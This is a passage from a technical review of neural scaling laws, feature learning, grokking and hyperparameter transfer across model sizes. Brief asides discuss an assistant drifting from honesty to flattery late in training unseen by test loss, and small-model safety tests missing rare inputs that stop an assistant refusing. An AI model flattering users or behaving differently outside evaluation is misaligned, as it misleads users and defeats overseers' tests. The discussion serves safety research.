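*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* includes a small language-model test in an appendix. The authors trained a four-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, once with almost fixed features and once with changing ones. The second run's exponent was roughly double the first's, and the prediction fitted "somewhat well" early in training. This is weaker evidence than the image results. They took *β* from the first run's loss curve instead of measuring it from the kernel, and they used the first approximation, *β*(2 − *β*), instead of the final formula. The two are almost equal for small *β*, so the test could hardly show which was more accurate. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with a different loss and with optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight.

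Since 2*β*/(1 + *β*) increases with *β*, whichever of two architectures learns faster in the lazy regime should also learn faster in the rich regime. If this prediction holds, researchers could compare architectures by computing their kernels, without training them. The authors say it needs more testing, and the late speed-up on CIFAR-5M is a reason for caution, because the starting kernel did not predict it.

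Other groups have begun to study other kinds of network. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives exponents for two simple kinds of nonlinear network in terms of the number of examples and the strength of weight decay. *Understanding Scaling Laws via Neural Feature Learning Dynamics* describes how features evolve in residual networks as width and depth go to infinity together.

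### How strongly a network should learn features

The solvable model suggests that some feature learning is much better than none on hard tasks, but it leaves open how much is best. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They divided each network's output by a constant, also called *γ*, which they varied from 0.00001 (very lazy) to 100,000 (very rich), and searched for workable learning rates at each value. The architectures included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, as well as vision transformers. The data were MNIST-1M, CIFAR-5M and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of a standard photograph collection, with random rotations and crops to avoid exact repetition.

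The best learning rate grew as *γ*² when *γ* was small and as *γ*^(2/*L*) when it was large, where *L* is the number of layers. For a four-layer network, the best learning rate rises 10,000-fold as *γ* goes from 0.001 to 0.1, but only 10-fold as *γ* goes from 10 to 1,000. An experimenter who kept the learning rate fixed, or used the small-*γ* rule throughout, could easily conclude that strong feature learning doesn't work.

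A model with a single adjustable number accounts for both rules. Replace the network by a chain of *L* equal weights *w* that start at 1, and train it on one example with target 1:

loss = ½ ((*w*^*L* − 1)/*γ* − 1)²

The loss is zero at *w* = (1 + *γ*)^(1/*L*), where its curvature is *L*²*w*^(2*L*−2)/*γ*². Gradient descent overshoots and fails to settle if the learning rate exceeds two divided by this curvature. When *γ* is small, *w* hardly moves from 1, so the highest stable rate is proportional to *γ*². When *γ* is large, *w* has to grow to about *γ*^(1/*L*), which raises the curvature, so the highest stable rate is proportional to *γ*^(2/*L*) instead.

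A network with large *γ* also needs a learning rate of at least about *γ*/*T* to change its features within *T* steps. In networks with more than two layers, this minimum rises faster with *γ* than the maximum does, so above some value of *γ* no learning rate works. Longer training raises this value.

With suitable learning rates and long enough training, networks with large *γ* usually matched or beat those with *γ* = 1, though the gains became marginal past a certain *γ*. Loss also fell along a steeper power law in the rich networks than in the lazy ones, and raising *γ* further did not steepen it. This agrees with the solvable model, in which the strength of feature learning doesn't affect the final exponent.

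When feature learning is very strong, the loss stays flat for a long time, then drops suddenly, sometimes in several steps. During the flat period the network's features are already moving towards the task, which Atanasov and colleagues call "silent alignment". The term refers to the match between features and task, not AI alignment. If training stops during this plateau, the network looks worse than a lazy one. In earlier experiments that reused a limited dataset, strong feature learning harmed performance, so the advantage may depend on a steady supply of new data.

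### Different functions from the same data

Both studies measure performance on inputs similar to the training data, but the solvable model also has an implication for other inputs, which its authors don't discuss. With unlimited size and data, feature learning in this model mainly multiplies all the kernel's eigenvalues by the same growing factor. The student learns the same patterns in the same order, only sooner, so a lazy student and a rich one with equal loss would give nearly the same answers on any input. In the two-number example from the first section, multiplying *c*₁² and *c*₂² by a common factor leaves the answer to (1, −1) at 0.8. Lazy and rich versions of real networks seem to differ more. When Atanasov and colleagues compared outputs on held-out images, lazy networks agreed with one another almost exactly and fully trained rich networks agreed closely, but lazy and rich networks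 did not agree much with each other. Some of that difference may reflect the rich networks' higher accuracy, and the images were similar to those used in training. Still, the comparison suggests that feature learning affects which function a network learns as well as how quickly it learns. The solvable model mostly captures the change in speed, so it can't be used to tell whether feature learning has made an assistant more inclined to honesty or to flattery.

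## Grokking as a change from lazy to rich training

In most of the runs in the previous section, every step used new examples, so training and test loss fell together. A network trained repeatedly on the same small dataset can fit it perfectly and still fail on other data, and further training usually doesn't help. In grokking, test performance does improve, often quite suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data.

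In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They trained a transformer on half of all the division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show numerical order. The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to answer nearly all the test problems correctly.

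The wait depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a second task, combining permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of all possible problems, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other settings Power and colleagues tried. It became central to later explanations, although the million-step run did not use it.

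### A network that fits first and learns features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, looked for the simplest network that would grok. Their explanation is that the network starts out lazy, fits the training data with its initial features, and only later learns features that generalize. The target in their main example is a quadratic function of *D* random numbers:

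*y*(*x*) = ½(*β* · *x*)²

It depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction, *β*. The network has *N* hidden neurons:

*f*(*x*) = (*α*/*N*) Σᵢ *φ*(*w*ᵢ · *x*), where *φ*(*h*) = *h* + (*ε*/2)*h*²

Gradient descent trains the input weights *w*ᵢ to minimize the squared error on a fixed set of *P* examples, without weight decay. The output weights stay at one. The multiplier *α* controls how lazy the network is, as in the first section. The constant *ε* sets how strongly each neuron responds to the square of its input.

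Two averages over the neurons determine the network's output on every input. One is the mean weight vector, *w̄*. The other is a matrix, *M* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ, which records the directions in which the neurons point. In terms of these, *f*(*x*) = *α* *w̄* · *x* + (*αε*/2) *x*ᵀ*Mx*, and the test loss is

¼(|*β*|²/*D* − *αε* Tr *M*/*D*)² + ‖*αεM* − *ββ*ᵀ‖²/(2*D*²) + *α*²|*w̄*|²/*D*

The first term is the error in the overall size of the quadratic part (Tr *M* is the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries). The second shrinks as the neurons line up with *β*. The third comes from the linear part of the network's output, which is pure error because the target has no linear part.

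With random initial weights, *w̄* is close to zero and *M* is close to the identity matrix. The starting kernel is then *x* · *x*′ + *ε*²(*x* · *x*′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/*D* for linear functions and 2*ε*²/*D*² for the quadratic functions that make up most of the target. (The paper's main text has *ε* instead of *ε*² here, but the derivation in its appendix gives *ε*².) With *D* = 100 and *ε* = 0.5, the linear eigenvalue is 200 times the quadratic one, so the network learns linear functions far sooner.

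The network therefore begins by fitting a quadratic target with a linear function. This works fairly well on a small training set, because a linear function of 100 variables can fit about 100 points whatever their values. But it makes predictions on new inputs worse, because the target has the same value at *x* and −*x*, while a linear function has opposite values. The test loss therefore rises as the training loss falls.

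The remaining training error keeps the weights changing. *M* gradually turns towards *ββ*ᵀ, and the neurons' linear contributions cancel, which brings *w̄* back towards zero. In the run that Kumar and colleagues break down into the three terms, this begins after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and the test loss then falls.

The lazy phase can't last when the kernel is poorly suited to the target. For a given output scale, the squared distance the weights must move to fit the training labels *y* is about *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*, where *K* is the kernel matrix on the training data. Each component of *y* along an eigenvector of *K* adds its squared size divided by the eigenvalue, so the weights must move far to fit components with small eigenvalues. The lazy approximation holds only near the starting weights, so it fails before they have moved far enough to fit the labels.

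### Output scale, starting features and amount of data

Generalization is delayed in this model only if the network learns features slowly, starts with features that suit the target poorly, and has an intermediate amount of data.

When the output scale *α* is large, the features change slowly, and the test loss falls long after the training loss. As *α* decreases, this delay shortens continuously until the two losses fall together. In the limit of infinite *α*, the network never leaves its poor kernel solution. To compare networks fairly, Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by *α*², so that the networks' outputs change equally fast at the start.

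The match between the starting features and the target depends on *ε*. When *ε* is large, the test loss falls almost at once. When *ε* is small, the delay is longer but the final test loss is lower, apparently because the network has to learn good features rather than rely on mediocre ones. The researchers also varied the match directly by using eigenvectors of the starting kernel as labels for random data. The network generalized immediately with the leading eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th.

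With 50 training examples, the polynomial network never lost its linear part. With 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. A lazy network needs about *D*²/(2*ε*²) examples to learn the quadratic target, or 20,000 in the example above, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to *D*. Grokking occurs between these limits, but the paper doesn't derive the exact amount of data or the length of the delay. *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, a follow-up by Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, uses dynamical mean-field theory to derive a formula for the gap between the training and test losses. In their analysis, the delay arises only when training repeats the same data.

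### Tests on digits and modular arithmetic

A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent grokked without weight decay. Other researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues made it disappear by reducing *α* without changing the initial weights. They also reduced *α* in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, and the delay had vanished by *α* = 0.15. This was a harder test because they trained the transformer with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability given to the right answer, and AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay.

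The transformer doesn't fully fit this explanation, though. Its loss departed from the lazy approximation early in training, yet it still grokked. The researchers conclude that a change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary. In another of their tests, a student network imitates a teacher. The student seems to grok if an answer counts as correct only when it is within 0.001 of the teacher's, but its training and test losses fall together throughout, and the researchers call the apparent grokking a "mirage".

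Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found the same sequence in a different task. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, they trained networks to report whether a few hidden bits of the input contained an odd or even number of ones. At first the kernel's eigenfunctions supplied spurious features, but later the leading eigenfunctions matched the relevant bits.

### Weight norm, competing circuits and rounding errors

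Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had attributed the delay to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped and test loss is U-shaped, so large weights can fit the training data but only weights of intermediate size generalize. A network that starts with large weights fits the training data quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them. This accounts for the strong effect of weight decay, and it led Liu and colleagues to produce grokking on images, language and molecules.

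This explanation doesn't account for the networks of Kumar and colleagues, which grokked without weight decay while their weight norm grew. Kumar and colleagues reinterpret the earlier findings by treating large initial weights as one way to make a network lazy, and weight decay as a way to pull it out of the lazy regime by continually changing its kernel. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising *α* from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) partly reconciles the two views. In its analysis, the network quickly approaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one as it reduces its weight norm while still fitting the data.

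Vikrant Varma and co-authors proposed in 2023 that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete inside the network. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical dataset size, the general rule needs smaller weights than memorizing does, so weight decay favours it. This explains why a network that has grokked can lose the ability to generalize if training continues on too little data, an effect that *When Data Falls Short* (2025) calls "ungrokking". The lazy-to-rich account doesn't address this reversal. Kumar and colleagues accept that the network has two ways of solving the task, but they reject smaller weights as the general reason for the switch, because their generalizing solutions had larger weights than the networks started with.

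None of this explains why networks trained with cross-entropy so often need weight decay to grok. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the problem to rounding. After a network has answered every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its output scores, which leaves its answers unchanged. Once the right answer's score exceeds the others by roughly 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly zero. The gradient that would strengthen the right answer disappears too, and learning stops.

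The proposed remedies support this diagnosis. With more precise arithmetic, learning stopped later and test accuracy rose further. Replacing the usual function that converts scores into probabilities produced grokking without weight decay, again while the weights grew. Using an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only rescales the scores eliminated the delay. However, the mechanism can't explain the polynomial example, which uses squared error, because enlarging the outputs of a network that already fits its targets doesn't reduce that error.

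Grokking doesn't always involve feature learning either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found delayed generalization in linear regression, which has no internal features to change. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) derives the same delay for a linear classifier close to a critical point. Delayed generalization therefore seems to have several causes. The lazy-to-rich account is most convincing for networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent, where the loss formula shows which part of the network changes and when.

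### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) object to how the transformer test used *α*. Dividing the learning rate by *α*² is correct for squared error and plain gradient descent. But AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the output by *α* leaves its steps roughly unchanged. Under the *α*² rule, reducing *α* from 1 to 0.15 makes the steps about 44 times larger. It also strengthens weight decay, which common implementations multiply by the learning rate. Either change can speed up grokking. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and transformers with larger *α* generalized sooner. This removes much of the transformer test's support for the theory but doesn't affect the polynomial results.

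*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), by a team partly based at the Kempner Institute, raises a second challenge, about timing. It measures how easily a linear classifier could separate the network's internal representations by answer. The measure is the smallest number of dimensions to which the representations can be randomly compressed and still have an even chance of being separable. If features stayed fixed until grokking, this number would stay flat and then drop.

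Instead it fell gradually. Across three algorithmic tasks, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall on training data, and 5 to 50 per cent on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile the last layer adapted faster, in a direction that favoured the training examples. The finding rules out a strict two-stage reading but is consistent with slow feature learning, which a large but finite *α* produces.

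Chou and colleagues also dispute the MNIST example. Its training recipe multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The network's internal representations got worse before test accuracy rose, and accuracy reached only about 80 per cent. With normal initial weights and the full dataset, the delay disappeared. They conclude that this case reflects a poor training recipe more than a real improvement in the features.

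Researchers disagree about how sudden the internal change is. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that the kernel changes well before test performance improves, which agrees with Chou and colleagues. But it also finds that manifold capacity, a measure closely related to theirs, rises rapidly at the same time as grokking. This disagreement matters for forecasting because a measure that changes only when behaviour does can't give advance warning.

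### Mice that keep practising

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, looked for a similar hidden improvement in animals. They reanalysed recordings from the smell-processing cortex of four mice that had learned to pick out one target odour from hundreds of others. The mice mastered the task in about eight days and then practised for another 18. During the extra practice, their behaviour hardly changed, but their neural responses to target and non-target odours continued to separate. Responses on the hardest trials moved further from the boundary that a classifier drew between the two kinds of response. Mice that practised for longer also tended to do better on new odours that shared one ingredient with the target.

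A small artificial network trained on an imitation of the task behaved similarly. Its training loss levelled off by about epoch 1,000, and its accuracy on the difficult new odours jumped later. The animal evidence is suggestive at best, because the study recorded only about 15 neurons per day and did not control how long the features kept changing. Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cortex starts out lazy or rich, because nobody tested the mice on new odours during training. The study therefore supports the claim that learning continues after mastery, but not the claim that the brain changes from lazy to rich learning.

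### Forecasting a late change in behaviour

If a network's features change before its behaviour does, a developer might be able to predict a change in behaviour that would otherwise come as a surprise after training seemed finished. Such early signs exist on small tasks. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) finds that test inputs with the same answer begin to cluster inside the network thousands of epochs before accuracy jumps. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) finds that the effective dimensionality of the representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use, changes before the network generalizes. Directly changing the geometry of the representations made grokking up to 52 times faster in some settings and delayed or prevented it in others, so the geometry seems to affect whether and when grokking happens.

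Researchers who recognize a sign of grokking after it happens can't necessarily use that sign to predict it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) points out that features can also settle into a solution that doesn't generalize, such as when data are scarce or noisy. In that case, feature movement alone would give a false alarm. The clustering measure avoids this problem only because it uses the correct answers to the test inputs, so researchers have to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

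None of these experiments involves a disposition. Chou and colleagues suggest that their measures could help to detect misalignment before deployment, but leave this to future work. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would mean continuing to train an assistant after its loss had levelled off, tracking its features on questions where the user is mistaken, and predicting when it would stop agreeing with the user and start correcting them.

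### Inputs unlike the training data

Grokking shows that a network's answers to new inputs can change completely while its answers to the training examples stay almost the same. In the polynomial model, *w̄* and *M* determine the output on any input, even one unlike the training data. If training reaches the exact solution, the network is right everywhere. If a small error in *M* remains, making inputs ten times longer than usual multiplies the resulting squared error by 10,000. Kumar and colleagues didn't test such inputs in the polynomial model. Their closest test used difficult new odours in the artificial version of the mouse task. In both models, a single rule defines the right answers, and held-out examples show when the network has found it. In the first section's example, held-out questions don't distinguish the honest assistant from the flatterer, so an assistant could change from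 one to the other late in training without the fall in test loss that makes grokking visible.

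## Predicting large networks from small ones

Researchers can train a small grokking transformer hundreds of times to see what each setting does. Nobody can afford this with a large language model, so developers tune settings such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on a small network and reuse them on a large one. This practice, called hyperparameter transfer, works only if both networks train in much the same way. Width and depth affect how strongly a network learns features, so developers have to adjust for differences in both. If the adjustment is good enough, developers might also be able to use a small network to predict how a large one will behave.

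### Why wider networks become lazy

Take a network with one hidden layer of *N* neurons:

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*N*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*(*w*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *φ* is a fixed nonlinear function and the *a*ᵢ are random numbers of order one. A sum of *N* random terms of either sign typically has size √*N*, so dividing by √*N* keeps the starting output the same size at every width.

The gradient for each neuron contains the factor 1/√*N*, so one gradient step on an example with an error of about one changes the neuron's input, *w*ᵢ · *x*, by about *η*/√*N*. That changes the output by about *η*/*N*. Gradient descent moves every neuron in the direction that reduces the error, so the *N* contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about *η* in total. A network 100 times as wide therefore makes the same progress on the task while each neuron's input changes a tenth as much.

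With the 1/*N* scaling from the first section and a learning rate multiplied by *N*, each neuron's input and the network's output both change by about *η*, regardless of width.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corresponding rules for every layer of a deep network and called them the maximal update parameterization, or μP. In a later experiment, Yang, Hu and co-authors tuned a 40-million-parameter model and reused its settings on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model, according to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), which adds that batch size and training duration don't necessarily transfer. The rules also depend on the optimizer. With AdamW, the learning rate of the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to width. For one version of Muon, a newer optimizer, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth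 Scaling* (2026) derives a learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of width.

### Where networks of different widths agree

The same learning rate could work well for two networks that give quite different answers. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) therefore compared networks of different widths directly in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-5M and ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and transformers on Wikipedia and web text, all in μP.

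Sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave similar outputs on individual inputs. The researchers tracked the score that each network gave to the correct answer for one held-out image or one hidden word, and these scores converged as width grew. Across the whole test set, the typical distance from the widest network's scores also shrank steadily, as did differences in internal features and in the transformers' attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Networks with the 1/√*N* scaling did not show this consistency.

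The width a network needed depended on the task. On CIFAR-5M, 128 channels per layer were enough for a full pass through five million images. Four passes through ImageNet required a width of about 512, and one pass through the Wikipedia text required about 4,000. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

On the harder tasks, networks of different widths stopped agreeing as training continued, and the narrower ones fell behind sooner. Late in training, the loss followed a power law in width, with an exponent that differed between tasks. The random-feature model later reproduced this pattern. Vyas and colleagues traced part of the gap to the kernel. Its eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks more of the task lay in patterns with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

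Repeating data caused further differences between networks of different widths. When the researchers trained on 200,000 images many times over, test performance converged at the largest widths, but loss on the training images did not. With 50,000 images and noise in half the labels, test performance also differed considerably between widths. In some cases, averaging several networks of each width reversed the usual order, and the narrower ones did better.

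### CompleteP and the depth of a network

μP keeps feature learning constant as a network gets wider but makes no correction for depth. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running representation *h* instead of replacing it. With *L* blocks, a depth rule multiplies each block's output, *F*, by a power of *L*:

*h*(*ℓ*+1) = *h*(*ℓ*) + *L*^(−*α*) *F*(*h*(*ℓ*))

At the start of training, the blocks' outputs behave like independent random steps. Their sum is about *L*^(1/2−*α*), so *α* must be at least 0.5 to keep the sum from growing with depth. Yang and co-authors had argued that 0.5 was the best value, though they thought settings could not truly transfer across depth at any value. Bordelon and co-authors had favoured 1.

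Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, a collaboration between the chip company Cerebras, Bordelon, Pehlevan and others, compared the two values. A toy model with a width of one shows the difference. Let each block multiply its input by two trainable weights, so that *F*(*h*) = *W*₂*W*₁*h*. For the network as a whole to change by a fixed amount, each block should contribute about 1/*L*. A change Δ*W* in one weight contributes about *L*^(−*α*)Δ*W*, so Δ*W* has to be about *L*^(*α*−1). Changing both weights also produces a term with the product of the two changes:

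*L*^(−*α*) × *L*^(2(*α*−1)) = *L*^(*α*−2)

This term is the block's departure from its linear approximation. Its size relative to the main contribution of 1/*L* is *L*^(*α*−1). When *α* = 0.5, going from 2 blocks to 128 reduces this ratio to an eighth of its value, so each block gets closer to lazy training as the network gets deeper. When *α* = 1, the ratio is the same at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the rule with *α* = 1 CompleteP, because every layer continues to learn features.

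For AdamW, the main adjustments for a network *m* times as wide and *k* times as deep as the tuned one are:

| Setting | Adjustment for width | Adjustment for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial hidden weights | Divide by *m* | None |
| Learning rate of hidden weights | Divide by *m* | None |
| Weight decay of hidden weights | Multiply by *m* | None |
| Output of each block | None | Divide by *k* |
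| Final output scores | Divide by *m* | None |

The researchers tuned a two-layer transformer and tested the settings on networks of up to 128 layers. Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable as depth increased. They then trained models with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common compute-efficient ratio. At the largest size, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less compute than μP to reach the same loss in the best-shaped model, which had 32 layers. In a narrow model with 179 layers, it needed 34.4 per cent less. With *α* = 0.5, both models needed more compute than with μP.

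These percentages come from a scaling law fitted to only three model sizes. They also rely on a comparison with μP models that reused the learning rate tuned on a two-layer model, so a developer who retuned at full depth would probably see a smaller saving. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses a different optimizer, the best learning rate halved between 8 and 24 layers without a depth correction and barely changed with one. After separate tuning at each depth, the two versions reached about the same loss, so the benefit of the correction was that it reduced the tuning needed.

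Width rules alone were not enough in other tests either. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate tuned with μP on a 12-layer image model worked on ImageNet models of similar depth, but not on a much deeper one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether any rule gives reliable transfer across depth.

### Mixture-of-experts layers and reinforcement learning

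Many recent language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A developer can enlarge such a model by adding experts or by making each expert bigger. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to both kinds of growth. The method averages the outputs of the active experts and keeps the fraction of experts that are active fixed as their number grows. If one expert in four is active, each trains on about a quarter of the tokens. Reducing the fraction would give each expert less data per step, so its best settings could change.

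Dynamical mean-field theory supports this choice. In the limit of many wide experts, the training dynamics depend on the active fraction but not on the number or size of the experts. In the experiments, the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed nearly constant across models with 51 million to 2 billion parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Transfer between different active fractions was less reliable, as expected. *Complete-muE* (Peng, Dibua and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for going from an ordinary transformer to a mixture of experts, a move that changes both the architecture and the number of tokens per expert. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to batch size and length of training.

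Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the theory because an agent's actions determine the data it learns from. Two networks that differ slightly may collect different experience and then diverge further. Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CompleteP for RL*, tested whether the scaling rules still help agents that learn from scratch. Their agents learned more efficiently with CompleteP than with the lazy 1/√*N* scaling, and settings from smaller networks transferred more reliably to larger ones. The intended application is robotics and control, where reinforcement learning is quite different from the kind developers apply to pretrained language models.

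*Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a smaller study, gives a reason for caution. It trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, a standard beginner's problem. Agents with mean-field scaling, which keeps feature learning strong, reached the highest score but became unstable at large widths. An intermediate scaling, which the study calls μP, was stable but learned more slowly. Even the best score was only about 80 out of 500, so the comparison may not hold for agents that master the task.

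### Why the best learning rate stays the same

Networks of different widths can reach clearly different losses and still share the same best learning rate, so the existence of an infinite-width limit doesn't by itself explain why learning rates transfer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) establishes transfer across width for linear networks. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, connect this transfer to the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

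This eigenvalue sets the largest stable learning rate, because gradient descent overshoots if *η* times the eigenvalue exceeds two. It also rises during training, so the learning rate can transfer only if the eigenvalue rises in nearly the same way at every width.

To find out when it does, Lauditi and colleagues tracked the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The singular values of a random matrix fill a continuous band. As training adds structure to the weights, a few values separate from the band, and the theory predicts when they separate and how far they move. For deep linear networks, the calculation shows that the kernel's largest eigenvalue follows almost the same path at every width in μP. With 1/√*N* scaling, its path depends strongly on width, and the largest stable learning rate also changes with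 width.

Image networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted this description, and networks with 256 channels behaved much like those with 2,048. Language models did not fit it, because training reshaped the whole band of singular values instead of moving a few out of it. The researchers suspect the cause is the number of outputs, since a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens and may have a width of only 768. They have a simpler linear model for this case but have solved it for only one training step, so the explanation is weakest for language models, where developers most need transfer.

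*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) raises another doubt. Changing how the standard scaling treats the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, made hyperparameters transfer almost as well as they do under μP. Successful transfer may therefore depend more on scaling that one layer correctly than on feature learning throughout the network.

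### Small models as stand-ins in safety tests

If small and large networks of one family learn nearly the same function, developers could run behavioural tests on a small model, where testing costs less and a failure does less harm. The networks' agreement on individual images and words is the best evidence for this, because two networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes.

But the agreement is closest where extra width brings little benefit. Developers build larger language models because they perform better, so some of their answers must differ from those of smaller models. Vyas and colleagues also held training time fixed across widths and made no claim about what happens when both increase together, which is how developers usually scale models. Post-training is a further difficulty because it may repeat a small dataset or use human ratings that contain errors, and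 repeated data with noisy labels produced some of the largest differences between widths.

An average can also hide rare disagreements. Suppose two models give identical scores on all but one input in 10,000, where their scores differ by 10 points. The root-mean-square difference, the kind of average that Vyas and colleagues used, is only 0.1. But if users ask a million questions a day, the models will disagree on about 100 of them. Safety testers may be looking for just such an input, such as an unusual request that makes an assistant stop refusing.

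Some abilities are missing from small models. In the random-feature model, a student with 1,000 features learns only about 1,000 patterns, so it can't show a behaviour that depends on the 5,000th, however long it trains. Jason Wei and co-authors reported in 2022 that language models became able to do certain tasks, including some arithmetic, only above a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of a gradual improvement. Gradual improvement is nearly as troublesome for a safety test. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 per cent of the time completes the task in about 1 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes it in about 67 per cent. Testers who counted only the smaller model's completed tasks could easily conclude that its successor posed no risk.

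A safer approach would be to run the same behavioural test at several widths and check whether the results converge. If they are still changing at the largest width tested, a small model is a poor substitute for the full one. Even if they converge, the full model could have an ability that the smaller ones lack, so it would still need its own tests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The theory of infinitely wide networks applies to any fixed input, so sufficiently wide networks should agree on off-distribution inputs too. They may need to be much wider, because training doesn't directly correct errors on those inputs. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose that *c*₁² and *c*₂² are each the average of *N* squared random numbers from a standard bell curve. Networks of every width fit the training data exactly, but their answers to (1, −1) scatter around zero by about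 1/√*N*, or 0.1 for *N* = 100 and 0.01 for *N* = 10,000. Vyas and colleagues took their test inputs from the same sources as the training data, so they did not measure agreement on off-distribution inputs. If small and large networks did agree there, a developer could question a small assistant to find out whether a large one would be honest or flattering. The developer would still have to observe the small assistant's behaviour, because scaling rules can at best preserve a disposition across sizes and don't predict which disposition training will produce.

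## Batch size, optimizers and the quadratic model of pretraining

Scaling rules such as CompleteP help developers adjust settings for a wider or deeper network, but they do not specify how many examples to process at each step, how to change the learning rate during a run or which optimizer to use. Kakade's group has studied these choices with a model in which the loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the weights. This model is even simpler than the random-feature model. Kakade presented the work in July 2026 in a plenary talk at ICML, "How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?"

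### Critical batch size

At each training step, the optimizer averages the gradient over a batch of examples. Many processors can share a batch, so a developer with enough of them can double the batch without making each step much slower. While batches are small, doubling them halves the number of steps needed, so training takes half the time for the same compute. Once the averaged gradient is accurate, extra examples hardly improve it. The critical batch size is the size beyond which doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps.

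This change is gradual, so any measurement needs a cut-off. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, chose the batch size at which a run needs 20 per cent more steps than proportional scaling predicts. They found that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss fits

steps = *S* + *E*/*B*

where *B* is the batch size, *S* is a minimum number of steps that no batch size can avoid, and *E* is roughly the number of examples needed when batches are small. With a reference batch of 256 text sequences, the critical size is then *E*/(5*S*) + 1.2 × 256. If *S* is 2,000 and *E* is 5 million, that is about 807 sequences. The run takes about 8,200 steps instead of 21,500, but uses 20 per cent more data.

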